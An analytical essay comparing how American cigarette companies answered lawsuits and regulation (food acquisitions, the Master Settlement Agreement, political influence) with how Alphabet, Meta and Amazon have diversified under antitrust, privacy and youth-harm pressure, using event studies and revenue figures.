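# Tobacco industry strategy as a precedent for how dominant technology firms respond to regulatory threat

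## What threatened the cigarette companies, and what threatens the technology platforms?

From the 1950s to the end of the century, American cigarette companies faced regulatory threat, meaning the prospect of losing profits or freedom of action through laws, government lawsuits or court orders. They bought unrelated businesses, settled with the US states and worked to shape politics, and they were still selling cigarettes when the century ended. Critics now accuse Google, Meta (Facebook's parent company), Amazon, Apple and Microsoft of following the same "playbook", a popular term for the tactics that threatened industries are said to copy from tobacco. These five are platform firms, which run digital services connecting users, advertisers or sellers. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on whether the two industries faced the same kind of threat.

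### The cigarette makers and their troubles

A handful of companies made nearly all American cigarettes. R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and Liggett & Myers took their modern form in 1911, when the Supreme Court broke up the American Tobacco Company as a monopoly. Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson grew large later. By 1996 Philip Morris, Brown & Williamson and Reynolds's parent, RJR Nabisco, accounted for about 90% of US production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Tobacco Industry in Domestic and World Markets*. When the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, reviewed a merger of Reynolds and Brown & Williamson, it counted Lorillard as a fourth large maker and put Liggett and Commonwealth at roughly 3% of the market each (FTC, 2004).

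The cigarette companies' troubles began with medical research. By the early 1950s several studies had found that people with lung cancer were much more likely to have smoked than comparable people without it, and in 1953 researchers produced tumours in mice using condensed cigarette smoke. An American Cancer Society study of 180,000 older men, announced in 1954, found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of nonsmokers. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) dates the industry's joint strategy to December 1953, when company executives met. With advice from the firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up a research body under their own control and published a nationwide "Frank Statement" professing concern for public health. Cigarette consumption dipped in 1953 and 1954, recovered sharply, and peaked at about 4,400 a year per adult in the early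 1960s, around the time the Surgeon General's 1964 report declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in men.

The evidence did lead smokers to sue. They argued that the companies were liable, meaning legally responsible for harm and usually required to pay for it, because the companies had been careless or had sold a product unfit for use. Individuals filed 808 such cases between 1954 and 1984, by one count in the U.S. Surgeon General's *Regulatory Efforts*, and none of them collected anything. The companies refused to settle and argued every motion they could. Plaintiffs' lawyers mostly worked for a share of any winnings, so delay alone could ruin them. A lawyer who had defended Reynolds wrote in an internal memo that the company won by making the other side spend all its money.

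The companies also had a good argument to put to juries. Packs carried a government warning from 1966, so the companies could argue that smokers had known the risk and chosen it, even while denying that the risk was real. Rose Cipollone, a dying New Jersey smoker, sued in 1983, and in 1988, four years after her death, a jury awarded $400,000. An appeal court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court left some claims open but ruled that a 1969 federal law blocked any claim that later cigarette advertising had failed to warn of the risk. This was an example of preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from applying their own, often stricter, rules. The Cipollone family's lawyer gave up the case that year, after the industry had spent at least $75 million on it by *Time* magazine's estimate.

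Limits on marketing were a mixed threat to the cigarette companies. The 1965 law that required warnings on packs also barred the FTC from taking new action on cigarette advertising for four years, and observers at the time thought the industry had accepted the warnings to get this freeze. In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded the broadcasting regulator to make stations that ran cigarette commercials air antismoking messages too. The three big networks aired 1,300 of these messages in 1968, and consumption fell from 4,197 cigarettes per head in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. Congress then banned broadcast cigarette commercials from 1971. The antismoking messages also went off the air, and consumption rose. The five major companies moved into print, raising their magazine spending from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976. The broadcast ban may have helped the industry for a few years, even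 though it seems the harshest of these measures.

Second-hand smoke threatened the companies more than the harm to smokers did, because nonsmokers had not chosen the risk. Campaigners in California and elsewhere took up the issue in the early 1970s, before there was much evidence of harm, and Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973. Studies from Greece, Japan and the United States linked second-hand smoke to disease in 1980 and 1981. After the Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that it caused lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers, local restrictions spread quickly. The number of communities with them almost quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300. The courts followed more slowly. HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* recounts how about 60,000 flight attendants sued as a group over smoke in aircraft cabins, and how the companies agreed in 1997 to pay $300 million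 for a research foundation.

The states did the most damage to the cigarette companies. A state's attorney general, its chief lawyer and in most states an elected politician, can sue in the state's name. Between 1993 and 1998 almost every state sued to recover what Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had spent on sick smokers. The freedom-of-choice defence was little use against the states because they had not chosen to smoke, and they had the money to outlast the companies' delaying tactics. Their lawsuits also forced the companies to release internal files. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) describes a national deal of June 1997 as settling litigation largely in return for tax increases on cigarettes. The deal needed Congress to act, and the Senate rejected the bill. Four states settled separately. The other 46 signed the Master Settlement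 Agreement (MSA) of November 1998, under which the companies accepted marketing limits and promised $206 billion over 25 years.

Smokers kept suing. A jury awarded Grady Carter $750,000 in 1996, and in 2001 he became the first smoker to collect on a verdict against a cigarette company, according to HHS's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*. In 2000 a Florida jury set punitive damages, which punish rather than compensate, at $145 billion. The state's Supreme Court cancelled that award but let the smokers sue individually and rely on the jury's findings about the companies' conduct. By the end of 2013 they had won 71 of 105 such trials. The Florida award is an extreme example of expropriation risk, the chance that courts, legislatures or tax authorities will take a company's wealth.

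### Three kinds of pressure on platform firms

Antitrust law forbids a company to win or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, and a firm that loses a case can lose a whole line of business or the contracts that bring it customers. Courts can impose two kinds of remedy. A structural remedy splits a company or forces a sale, as when the Supreme Court broke up American Tobacco in 1911. A conduct remedy keeps the company intact but orders it to change its behaviour, for instance to stop paying phone makers to favour its search engine. US authorities have brought antitrust cases against all five firms, starting with Microsoft in the 1990s.

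Privacy law restricts what companies may do with personal data. A company that breaks it can be fined or lose the use of the data, which is worse for a firm that sells targeted advertising. Fines so far have not always had much effect. Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group, listed a $170 million penalty over children's privacy among the supposed turning points for big technology firms that had led to "nothing much".

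The newest pressure comes from families, school districts and state attorneys general who say that social media harms young users. Their lawsuits can force a company to pay large damages and give up the product features that keep people scrolling. Unlike the smokers who sued cigarette companies, these plaintiffs must contend with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. Their lawsuits therefore tend to attack the design of the service instead of its content.

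Many government cases end in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. A company that breaks one has to answer to a judge who already has authority over it, whereas a company that breaks a private contract can expect a new lawsuit. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states is the closest the platforms have come to the tobacco pattern.

Axios' *Why Big Tech is harder to rein in than tobacco* contrasts cigarette companies, which sold roughly the same product year after year, with platforms that differ in what they sell and the complaints they cause, and that keep changing. Critics who agree that something is wrong ask for anything from fines to break-ups. A loss for one cigarette maker was usually bad news for all of them, but it is much less clear that an antitrust ruling against Google has any bearing on Meta's liability to teenagers.

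### How an event study works

Much of the argument about whether a corporate strategy worked depends on how investors valued it, which researchers usually measure with an event study. This method uses the share price movement that general market movements do not explain to estimate how investors judged an event.

Suppose a platform firm is worth $500 billion, and over the past year its shares have tended to move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day a court orders the firm to sell a subsidiary, the market falls 1%, so the firm's shares should fall about 1.2%, but they fall 5.2%. The extra 4%, worth $20 billion, is the abnormal return, the part of the change that the study attributes to the event. The researcher then compares it with how far the shares usually stray from their predicted path. If they commonly stray 1.6% on days without major news, a 4% gap is two and a half times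 the usual variation and probably isn't chance, while a 1% gap could easily be.

The $20 billion figure may understate the full cost of the forced sale. If investors had already put the chance of a sale at 60%, the ruling added only the remaining 40% of the loss, and the full cost is $50 billion. Researchers can't observe that probability, so they look for events that surprised investors, or add up abnormal returns over several days in case news leaked early. Other news on the same day also distorts the estimate. Officials released the 1964 Surgeon General's report on a Saturday, partly to soften its effect on the stock market, so researchers studying it have to start from Monday's prices, after investors had read the Sunday papers. Event studies also measure what shareholders expected, which may be wrong, and leave out what happened to smokers or users.

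### Where the comparison came from

Public Knowledge traces the comparison to at least 2018 and an interview with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. The best-known version came from Tim Kendall, Facebook's first Director of Monetization, who testified to a House committee on 24 September 2020 at the hearing *Mainstreaming Extremism* (2020). In *Testimony of Tim Kendall*, he wrote that Facebook "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook" and tried from the start to make its service addictive. He wrote that cigarette makers added sugar and menthol so that smokers could hold smoke in their lungs for longer, and ammonia to speed nicotine to the brain. Facebook, he wrote, added status updates, photo tagging and likes, and then learned to deliver inflammatory posts to the people most likely to react.

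Kendall was talking about product design. The testimony contains no evidence that anyone at Facebook studied the tobacco companies, and Kendall also doubted having been able to foresee where the work would lead, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate copying. Jones and Sunderland (2025), two staff members of the reform group Issue One, stretch the remark in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*. They quote it as an admission about politics and power and omit the half of the sentence about addiction. Their argument that platforms copy tobacco's political methods therefore depends on their other evidence.

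The usual rebuttal comes from Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs. It is often set against Kendall's testimony, but Clegg made it a year later, on 3 October 2021, to a television interviewer who said that part of him felt he was talking to the head of a tobacco company. Clegg called such comparisons "profoundly false", according to the transcript of CNN's *Reliable Sources* (2021). He argued that a third of the world's population used Facebook's apps because they enjoyed them, and that the company had no incentive to spread hateful material because the advertisers who fund it did not want to appear beside it. The first reason is weak. Public Knowledge reported an NPR correspondent's reply that about 30% of the world smoked in the 1990s, when the tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand went on television. The second identifies a real difference, since smokers paid for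 their own cigarettes. But it answers a complaint about hate speech, and hardly applies to a teenager who cannot stop scrolling through pictures that advertisers are happy to appear beside.

People still compare social media with tobacco. After Denmark's prime minister said she would rather have her children smoke than be alone on social media, the British anti-smoking charity ASH objected to ranking the harms. ASH's *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026) argues that the useful similarity lies in how governments respond when evidence of harm conflicts with powerful commercial interests. That similarity can be checked without first settling how dangerous social media is.

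### What would count as evidence

The strategies to test are diversification (buying or building businesses outside a company's main line), settlement, and political influence. Ordinary companies use all three, so a platform firm's use of one is little evidence that it is responding as the tobacco industry did.

An acquisition looks like tobacco-style diversification if a legal or regulatory threat plausibly drove it. Acquisitions should increase after the threat does, and the new business should be beyond the reach of the laws or lawsuits in question. A social network that buys another social network fails the second condition because it increases its exposure to the same threat. Statements from executives or internal papers giving the threat as the reason would strengthen the case.

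Settlements can be compared by what the company got for its money. The Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) spread payments over decades and ended a whole category of government claims. A platform settlement that does the same resembles the MSA, unlike a one-off fine, and the resemblance is closer if customers end up bearing the cost or smaller rivals end up bound by the terms.

Political influence is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. Jones and Sunderland put big technology firms' spending on lobbying Congress at $50 million for the third quarter of 2025, but lobbying is legal and common to every large industry. The tobacco record includes research funded to draw attention away from cigarettes, and a weak federal law that held off stronger rules. Comparable evidence about a platform firm would be hidden funding, research commissioned or buried to protect a legal position, or support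 for a mild law because it blocks a strict one. Such evidence is mostly in company files. Litigation made tens of millions of pages of tobacco documents public, while the best-known leak from a platform firm, by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen in 2021, contained thousands. Lawsuits have since made more platform documents public, but the absence of an incriminating document is still weaker evidence about Meta than it would be about Philip Morris.

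## Why did cigarette companies buy food and beer businesses, and did it protect them?

By the end of 1988 Philip Morris and Reynolds, the makers of Marlboro and Winston cigarettes, also made Jell-O, Oreos and Velveeta. Their three largest food purchases had cost more than $23 billion. Both chief executives denied that lawsuits had driven the deals, and within twenty years neither company still owned its food businesses.

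### What they bought

Reynolds bought the maker of Hawaiian Punch in 1963 and several small food firms over the next four years. American Tobacco bought a biscuit maker, the Jim Beam distillery, a stapler company and Master Lock in 1966 and 1967. Alonso (1988), in *Diversification in the cigarette industry in the 1980's*, traced these purchases company by company and found that Reynolds had set up a task force to choose companies to buy, mainly to protect profits.

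Some of the early purchases were odd. In 1969 Reynolds bought the owner of Sea-Land, a container shipping line, and in 1970 it bought an oil company, partly to fuel the ships. A dock strike hurt Sea-Land in 1971, the oil business earned little at first, and a member of the Reynolds family asked in *Forbes* what people who were good at selling tobacco knew about ships or oil. Reynolds returned to groceries in 1979 with Del Monte, the canned fruit company, for $618 million. In 1985 it bought Nabisco for $4.9 billion and renamed itself RJR Nabisco.

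Philip Morris bought 53% of Miller Brewing in 1968 and the rest in 1970. With Philip Morris's money and marketing managers, Miller rose from seventh to second place among American brewers by the end of the 1970s, but its profits came nowhere near repaying the investment. The same approach failed with Seven-Up, which Philip Morris bought in 1978 and put up for sale in 1986. In November 1985, Philip Morris bought General Foods, the maker of Jell-O and Maxwell House coffee, for $5.6 billion. In October 1988 it offered $90 a share for Kraft, which refused. Philip Morris then paid $106 a share, or $12.9 billion, which was 77% above Kraft's share price before the first bid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *98% of Kraft Shares Tendered in Buyout, Philip Morris Says*.

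British American Tobacco (BAT), the owner of Brown & Williamson, expanded beyond supermarket goods. Its American arm owned the department stores Saks Fifth Avenue and Marshall Field, and in 1988 it was spending $5.2 billion on Farmers Group, a Los Angeles insurance company, as the Los Angeles Times' *With Cigarette Sales Down, Philip Morris Developed a Strong Craving for Food* reported. Loews, which owned Lorillard, also had insurers, hotels and cinemas.

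Food made up 59% of Philip Morris's sales in 1990, or $26.4 billion of $44.8 billion, according to Ding and Caswell's *A Framework for Analysis of Alternative Restructuring Strategies* (1991). ConAgra, the next largest food company in their sample, sold $17.3 billion. Food made up 45% of sales at RJR Nabisco.

Sales figures understate how much these companies depended on cigarettes, because cigarettes were far more profitable than food. In 1987, before the Kraft purchase, tobacco brought in 53% of Philip Morris's revenue and 80% of its operating profit, while food brought in 36% of revenue and 15% of profit. A dollar of tobacco sales therefore earned more than three and a half times as much operating profit as a dollar of food sales.

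### Why they bought

The simplest explanation is that Americans were giving up smoking. Cigarette sales had been flat or falling for six years when Philip Morris bid for Kraft, and analysts expected the decline to speed up. Profits kept rising, mainly because the companies raised prices and cut costs, but nobody could expect that to continue forever. One analyst said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Philip Morris wants to put $11 billion surplus in Kraft* that tobacco companies had to do such deals to stay large. This is a good reason for a manager to want Kraft but a weaker one for a shareholder, who could have taken the cigarette profits as dividends and bought Kraft shares without paying a 77% premium.

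Many economists suspected that the food purchases wasted shareholders' money and that the lawsuits had little to do with the purchases. Michael Jensen had argued in 1986 that managers with plenty of cash and few good uses for it in their own business tend to spend it on growth when they should return it to shareholders. Cigarette makers fitted that description about as well as any companies could. Analysts expected Philip Morris to generate $2 billion beyond what it needed for dividends and reinvestment.

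The companies may also have been trying to protect their wealth from expropriation risk. Smokers were suing again by 1985, with at least 30 cases pending. In *Tobacco Firms Rush to Diversify*, a *Washington Post* article from that year, Pyatt and Horwitz reported that J. Tylee Wilson of Reynolds said the Nabisco purchase was unrelated to the lawsuits. Hamish Maxwell of Philip Morris said the threat of lawsuits "played no specific role" in the decision to buy General Foods. Wall Street analysts were divided. David Goldman of Dean Witter thought it naive to believe the denials, and pointed out that a diversified company might put its cigarette business into bankruptcy and keep running the rest. John C. Maxwell of Furman Selz saw no connection, and thought the companies had spare cash that would do more for shareholders in a new business than in a bank deposit.

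The denials are weak evidence, because an executive who admitted to moving money out of the reach of sick smokers would have given the smokers' lawyers evidence to use in court. But Goldman was guessing too, and Philip Morris's description of the Kraft bid fits several motives. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the bid was "not necessarily a move away from tobacco but toward other things".

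The timing is slight evidence that cigarette companies were responding to the threat of regulation. Their purchases increased after the threat did, first in the years around the Surgeon General's 1964 report and again in 1985. The 1960s purchases prove little, because companies of all kinds were diversifying then. *50+ Years of Diversification Announcements* (Akbulut and Matsusaka, 2008) found that 70% of mergers between listed American companies in 1968–70 joined firms with no line of business in common. Between 1981 and 2006, only 20% did, so the big tobacco deals of 1985 and 1988 are harder to explain as imitation. But food and cigarettes are both cheap branded goods sold in the same shops, so food was closer to a cigarette company's existing business than oil was.

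### How owning a food company might deter expropriation

It isn't obvious why a government or a court would find it harder to take money from a company that owns Kraft. Shotts (2015), in *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem*, gives a formal account of when governments expropriate. A hold-up problem arises when one side has to invest first and the other side can then take the return. In the model a firm decides whether to build a factory, which would earn P1 in the short run and P2 in the long run, and the government taxes these profits at a rate t. Once the factory exists, the government can leave it alone and collect tP2 in future tax. Or it can seize the factory and earn aP2, where a is a number no greater than 1 that measures how well the government could run the place. Seizure also brings political benefits B, such as votes, and political costs C, such as the anger of employees. The tax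 on short-run profits comes in either way and drops out, so the government seizes the factory if

aP2 + B − C > tP2.

Suppose that P2 is 100, the tax rate is 30% and the government could run the factory almost as well as its owner, so a is 0.9. Seizure then brings in 90 instead of the 30 from taxes, and only a net political cost of more than 60 will deter it. If the factory is hard to run and a is 0.5, seizure brings in 50, and a net political cost of just over 20 is enough. Less intuitively, low taxes make seizure more likely, because a government that collects little from a company loses little by seizing it.

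Although Shotts models outright seizure and the cigarette companies feared damages and taxes, the model's terms still apply. Cash has an a of 1, because a court or a treasury can spend it at once, and a food company with factories to run should have a lower a. Food workers, farmers and suppliers raise C, because politicians who would readily punish a cigarette maker might hesitate to harm an employer in their own district. Diversification does not affect t, but the MSA did, by giving the states a continuing income from cigarette sales.

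The difficulty of running a food company probably did little to protect cigarette makers from lawsuits, because a claimant who won a judgment wouldn't have to run one. A court could force a sale, and other food companies would have paid well for Kraft or Nabisco. Diversification seems more likely to have helped by making regulation politically harder, and there is some evidence that the companies used it this way. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diversification*, executives of Reynolds's Del Monte led local business opposition to smoking restrictions in San Francisco, and executives of Philip Morris's Seven-Up did so in New York. Neither city is in a tobacco-growing state, and a cigarette company on its own would have had few allies there.

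### What investors thought of the purchases

Beneish, Jansen and colleagues (2008), in *Diversification to mitigate expropriation in the tobacco industry*, used share prices to test the argument that these purchases protected tobacco companies. They took it as well established that shareholders lose when large, cash-rich companies buy unrelated businesses, but found positive abnormal returns when tobacco companies did so.

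Beneish and colleagues found that investors valued a purchase more when it spread the company over more of the United States, which gave it influence in more political districts. Investors also valued purchases more when the buyer held more of its wealth in cash or in assets it could quickly turn into cash. Beneish and colleagues interpret the second result as a reward for converting cash into operating assets, such as factories, that are harder to take.

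The finding about cash matters most because Jensen's theory predicts the opposite. If managers were wasting spare money, investors should have reacted worst to acquisitions by the companies with the most of it. The finding about districts could more easily have another explanation. Food companies with plants all over the country are usually large and have well-known brands, which investors may have liked.

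Tobacco companies could have given their spare cash to shareholders instead of buying other businesses, but Beneish and colleagues found that the threat of expropriation limited such payments until 1998, when expropriation became certain. A huge special dividend would have shown juries and legislators how much there was to take, and creditors can ask a court to reverse payments that leave a company unable to meet its debts. The companies still returned some cash, and Pyatt and Horwitz reported in 1985 that they were buying back large amounts of their own shares. But if the threat reduced payouts, some of the money spent on Kraft would otherwise have stayed in a company that smokers were suing.

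Other research weakens the contrast with ordinary companies. Akbulut and Matsusaka measured abnormal returns over the three days around the announcements of 4,764 mergers from 1950 to 2006. When the two firms had no line of business in common, their combined value rose by 1.6% on average, about as much as in mergers between related firms. The buyer's shares fell by 0.6% on average, but buyers who paid in cash gained 0.7%, while those who paid in shares lost 1.7%, probably because investors take a share issue as a sign that managers think the shares are overpriced. They also tested Jensen's theory directly and found no sign that investors punished cash-rich firms with poor investment opportunities for diversifying.

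A cash-rich company in any industry could therefore expect a mildly positive reaction from investors when it paid cash for an unrelated business, so a positive return on a tobacco deal is not in itself evidence of protection from lawsuits. The average return also depends on the decade, since buyers of unrelated businesses did well in the late 1960s and slightly badly in the 1980s. The remaining evidence is the pattern within the tobacco industry, where gains rose with liquid assets and geographic spread. This is suggestive, but it shows what investors rewarded, not what executives intended. Other evidence indicates that diversification often disappointed. Ding and Caswell cite a study by Michael Porter of 33 large American companies, which on average later disposed of more than half the businesses they had bought in new industries.

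When Philip Morris bid for Kraft, investors thought the two companies were worth more together, but that Kraft's shareholders would get all of the gain and some of Philip Morris's money as well. Deseret News' *Morris bid for Kraft would create a giant* (1988) reported that Philip Morris's shares fell by about $5, to just under $95, in early trading after the bid, because investors feared that Kraft would dilute its earnings. With some 237 million shares, that was a loss of about $1.2 billion. Kraft's shares rose by about $27, a gain of about $3.3 billion. Philip Morris later raised its offer, and the final price was about 30 times Kraft's 1987 profit.

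The financing also complicates the idea that Philip Morris was turning exposed cash into safer assets. It planned to use only $1.5 billion of its own money and borrow up to $12 billion from banks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kraft to Be Sold to Philip Morris for $13.1 Billion*. It was therefore mostly converting future cigarette profits, which would go to the banks over the next five years instead of accumulating.

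### Why they split up again

Investors valued cigarette companies' food businesses less than other food businesses, which suggests they thought smokers' lawsuits could reach them. The investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts bought RJR Nabisco in 1989 for a record $24.7 billion, and the company's shares did badly after returning to the stock market in 1991. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) recounts that analysts widely blamed the risk that a court would one day sell off the food assets to pay damages.

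Two investors tried to profit from this. Bennett LeBow, who controlled the small cigarette maker Liggett, and Carl Icahn, a specialist in forcing changes on company boards, bought just under 5% of RJR Nabisco in 1995 and campaigned to separate Nabisco from the cigarettes. Their campaign added more than $1 billion to RJR Nabisco's value, after adjusting for market movements. In February 1996 a non-binding proposal for the split won 50.4% of the shareholder vote, but management ignored it. LeBow and Icahn then tried to replace the board. During the fight, LeBow broke with the industry by settling lawsuits with smokers and five states, which angered RJR Nabisco's other shareholders. He conceded defeat in April, and the shares lost virtually all of the gain. Hopes of a takeover may explain some of the original rise, but the shares rose and fell with the chance of a split, which suggests that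 Nabisco was worth more without Reynolds.

This seems to contradict Beneish and colleagues, who found that buying such businesses made cigarette companies more valuable, but both results can be right. Suppose investors expected claimants to take 50 cents of every dollar a cigarette company held in cash, but only 30 cents of every dollar it held in food assets. Buying a food business would then raise the company's value, and separating the food business afterwards would raise it again, because claimants could take even less of those assets from another owner.

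RJR Nabisco separated from Reynolds in June 1999, seven months after the MSA settled the states' lawsuits. A year later Philip Morris bought Nabisco's food business for $14.9 billion plus $4 billion of debt, ending a bidding war involving Icahn, according to The Seattle Times' *Phillip Morris buys Nabisco for $18.9 billion* (2000). On the same day, Reynolds bought Nabisco's former parent for $9.8 billion, as CNNfn's *Philip Morris to buy Nabisco* (2000) reported. At Philip Morris's price, the parent's 80% stake in the food business was worth about $11.9 billion, more than Reynolds paid for the whole company. Taxes and debts may account for some of the difference. But the parent had also owned Reynolds until the year before, so smokers could still try to sue it, and Reynolds was the only buyer that already faced those smokers' claims.

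Philip Morris kept its food business longer. It renamed itself Altria in 2003 and spun off its remaining 89% of Kraft in March 2007, which left tobacco as its only operating business. By then the legal threat had eased. Florida's Supreme Court had refused in 2006 to restore the $145 billion award to smokers, and the courts had ruled out penalties for past conduct in a federal racketeering case where the government had sought $280 billion.

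In 2008 Altria spun off Philip Morris International, which sold its cigarettes outside the United States. Investment Executive had reported a year earlier that analysts expected the split because the foreign business would be worth more without the litigation risk of American tobacco companies. The foreign business also earned more, with operating income of $6.2 billion in the first nine months of 2006, against $3.6 billion for the American cigarette business. Altria was now dividing itself according to which courts could reach which profits, a step more clearly connected to the lawsuits than any of its acquisitions.

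### What it protected

Diversification did not stop the lawsuits or make them cheaper to settle, and it did little for investors during the worst of them. Dahiya and Yermack calculated that a dollar invested in Philip Morris shares in August 1995 would have become $1.71 by September 1999. It would have become $1.28 in RJR Nabisco (and Reynolds after the split), $1.22 in Loews and $2.28 in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Loews, which also owned insurers and hotels, got only a quarter of its revenue from cigarettes by one count, yet it did worst of the three. These companies' shares had other problems, so the gap doesn't measure the cost of the lawsuits, but the non-tobacco businesses clearly didn't shield them from that cost.

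Diversification did preserve some cigarette profits through the dangerous years. Altria's shareholders received Kraft shares in 2007, so they owned the food business separately from the cigarette company. No court ever forced one of these companies to sell its food business to pay smokers. That may mean diversification protected those businesses, but the companies settled with the states before anyone tested it. The strategy was expensive, but it also kept the companies large and gave their managers more to run, as Jensen would have expected, and it won them allies in places that grew no tobacco.

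Recent purchases have stayed closer to cigarettes. Reynolds bought the smokeless tobacco company Conwood in 2006 and Altria bought U.S. Smokeless Tobacco in 2009, according to *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote "Harm Reduction" Products?*. The big cigarette companies later moved into e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. These products may replace lost cigarette sales, and the companies marketed smokeless tobacco to smokers for places where they could not smoke. But the products protect poorly against expropriation, because they face the same regulators and many of the same lawsuits.

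## Have technology platforms diversified for the same reason?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, now gets almost a quarter of its revenue from renting out computing power and related services, and Amazon gets most of its operating profit that way. Meta has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality. Each of these moves took the firm beyond the business that regulators and plaintiffs were attacking, as buying Kraft and Nabisco did for the cigarette makers.

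The tobacco results of Beneish and colleagues suggest four tests of whether a platform firm has diversified for the same reason. Its new businesses should be unrelated to the threatened one, spread the firm over more political districts, and turn cash into assets that are harder to seize. The firm should also hold back payments to shareholders while the threat lasts. But a firm could pass some of these tests by accident. For example, a company that builds warehouses to deliver parcels faster also ends up in more political districts.

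### How far the firms have moved from their main business

Google's antitrust troubles centre on search and advertising. In the third quarter of 2025, advertising brought in $74.2 billion, or 72.5% of Alphabet's revenue, according to investingLive's *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue* (2025). A year later, search brought in $63.35 billion of the company's $127.58 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026) and YouTube advertising another $11.2 billion (Cobb, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026), together 58% of the total. Advertisements that Alphabet places on other companies' sites earned about $7.35 billion in the 2025 quarter. That revenue probably barely changed over the year, because Google showed 14% fewer of these advertisements but charged 14% more for each (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026).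 Including it, advertising's share of revenue fell from 72.5% to roughly 64%, a large fall for one year.

Most of the fall came from the growth of Google Cloud, which sells computing power and software to businesses. Its revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, and it made 27% of Alphabet's operating income. The US government's two antitrust cases against Google, over search and advertising technology, do not concern the cloud business, so it is Alphabet's closest equivalent to Kraft. Google's AI products are less separate from the cases, because a judge's 2025 ruling on search also restricted the contracts Google can sign to distribute its Gemini assistant.

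The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over its online store, accusing it of penalising sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, made $46.0 billion of its $201.9 billion in sales but $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion in operating income (Amazon, 2026). Advertising was about 10% of sales, by the figures in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Cigarettes still earned most of Philip Morris's profit after it bought General Foods, whereas Amazon's store earns less than 40% of its profit, so a harsh ruling against the store would not affect most of the company's profit. But Amazon opened AWS in 2006, seventeen years before the FTC sued, so it can hardly have built AWS to protect itself from that case. AWS also faces regulators, since the European Commission began investigating in 2025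 whether to put AWS under its special rules for the largest platforms.

Meta has spent money on new businesses, but nearly all its revenue still comes from advertising. Advertising brought in $50.08 billion of its $51.24 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. In the third quarter of 2026, Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and smart-glasses division, took in $443 million and lost $4.13 billion, according to 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. Philip Morris, by contrast, was selling more food than cigarettes within five years of buying General Foods. Five years after Facebook renamed itself for the "metaverse", more than 99% of the company's revenue still comes from the apps that parents and states are suing over.

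### Alphabet's new structure and Facebook's new name

In August 2015 Larry Page, Google's co-founder, announced that Google would become a subsidiary of a new holding company, Alphabet, alongside smaller ventures such as Calico, which studies ageing. Page said this would make the company "cleaner and more accountable". Four months earlier the European Commission had formally accused Google of favouring its own shopping service in search results, so the timing would fit a defensive move.

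But the holding company structure did little to protect anything. When the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, it made Alphabet jointly liable for the part covering the period since the reorganisation. According to Rijo, Alphabet's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 include a $5.2 billion payment of another European fine, over the Android phone system. A holding company mainly protects its other subsidiaries if one of them goes bankrupt, as an analyst in 1985 imagined the cigarette business might. Google has never been close to bankruptcy, and in 2015 the other subsidiaries were worth little compared with it.

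Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, has explained the strategy in commercial terms. In Alphabet's 2026 letter to investors, he recalled deciding at the start to put AI first and to "grow sustainable businesses". Alphabet had revenue of $75 billion in 2015, and by the end of 2024 YouTube and Cloud alone were bringing in revenue at a rate of $110 billion a year. Pichai would not have cited lawsuits as a motive in a letter to shareholders even if they had been one, but the strategy would have made sense without them.

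Facebook's change of name looks more suspicious. It became Meta on 28 October 2021, weeks after Frances Haugen's leak. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the old name was too closely tied to one product and called the suggested link to the bad publicity ridiculous. His denial deserves about as much weight as those the tobacco executives gave in 1985. Philip Morris had also renamed itself Altria during its own legal troubles.

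The spending behind the name is harder to dismiss as public relations. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014, before most of its legal trouble. Days before the renaming, it told investors that its Reality Labs division would cut that year's operating profit by about $10 billion. It also had a commercial reason to want its own device. Most people reach its apps on phones whose software Apple or Google controls, and in 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking users, which Meta estimated would cost it $10 billion in sales the next year. I think a company trying to protect its money from legal claims would have put it into a profitable business, because the money spent on Reality Labs is out of claimants' reach only in the sense that it is gone.

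### Why antitrust reverses the tobacco logic

Buying Kraft didn't change Philip Morris's position in cigarettes, so it gave smokers no new grounds to sue. Antitrust law, however, forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, so a platform that buys a potential rival can give regulators a new reason to sue it. The FTC let Facebook (now Meta) buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in December 2020 to force the sale of both. Meta won the case in November 2025, after nearly five years at risk of losing both companies.

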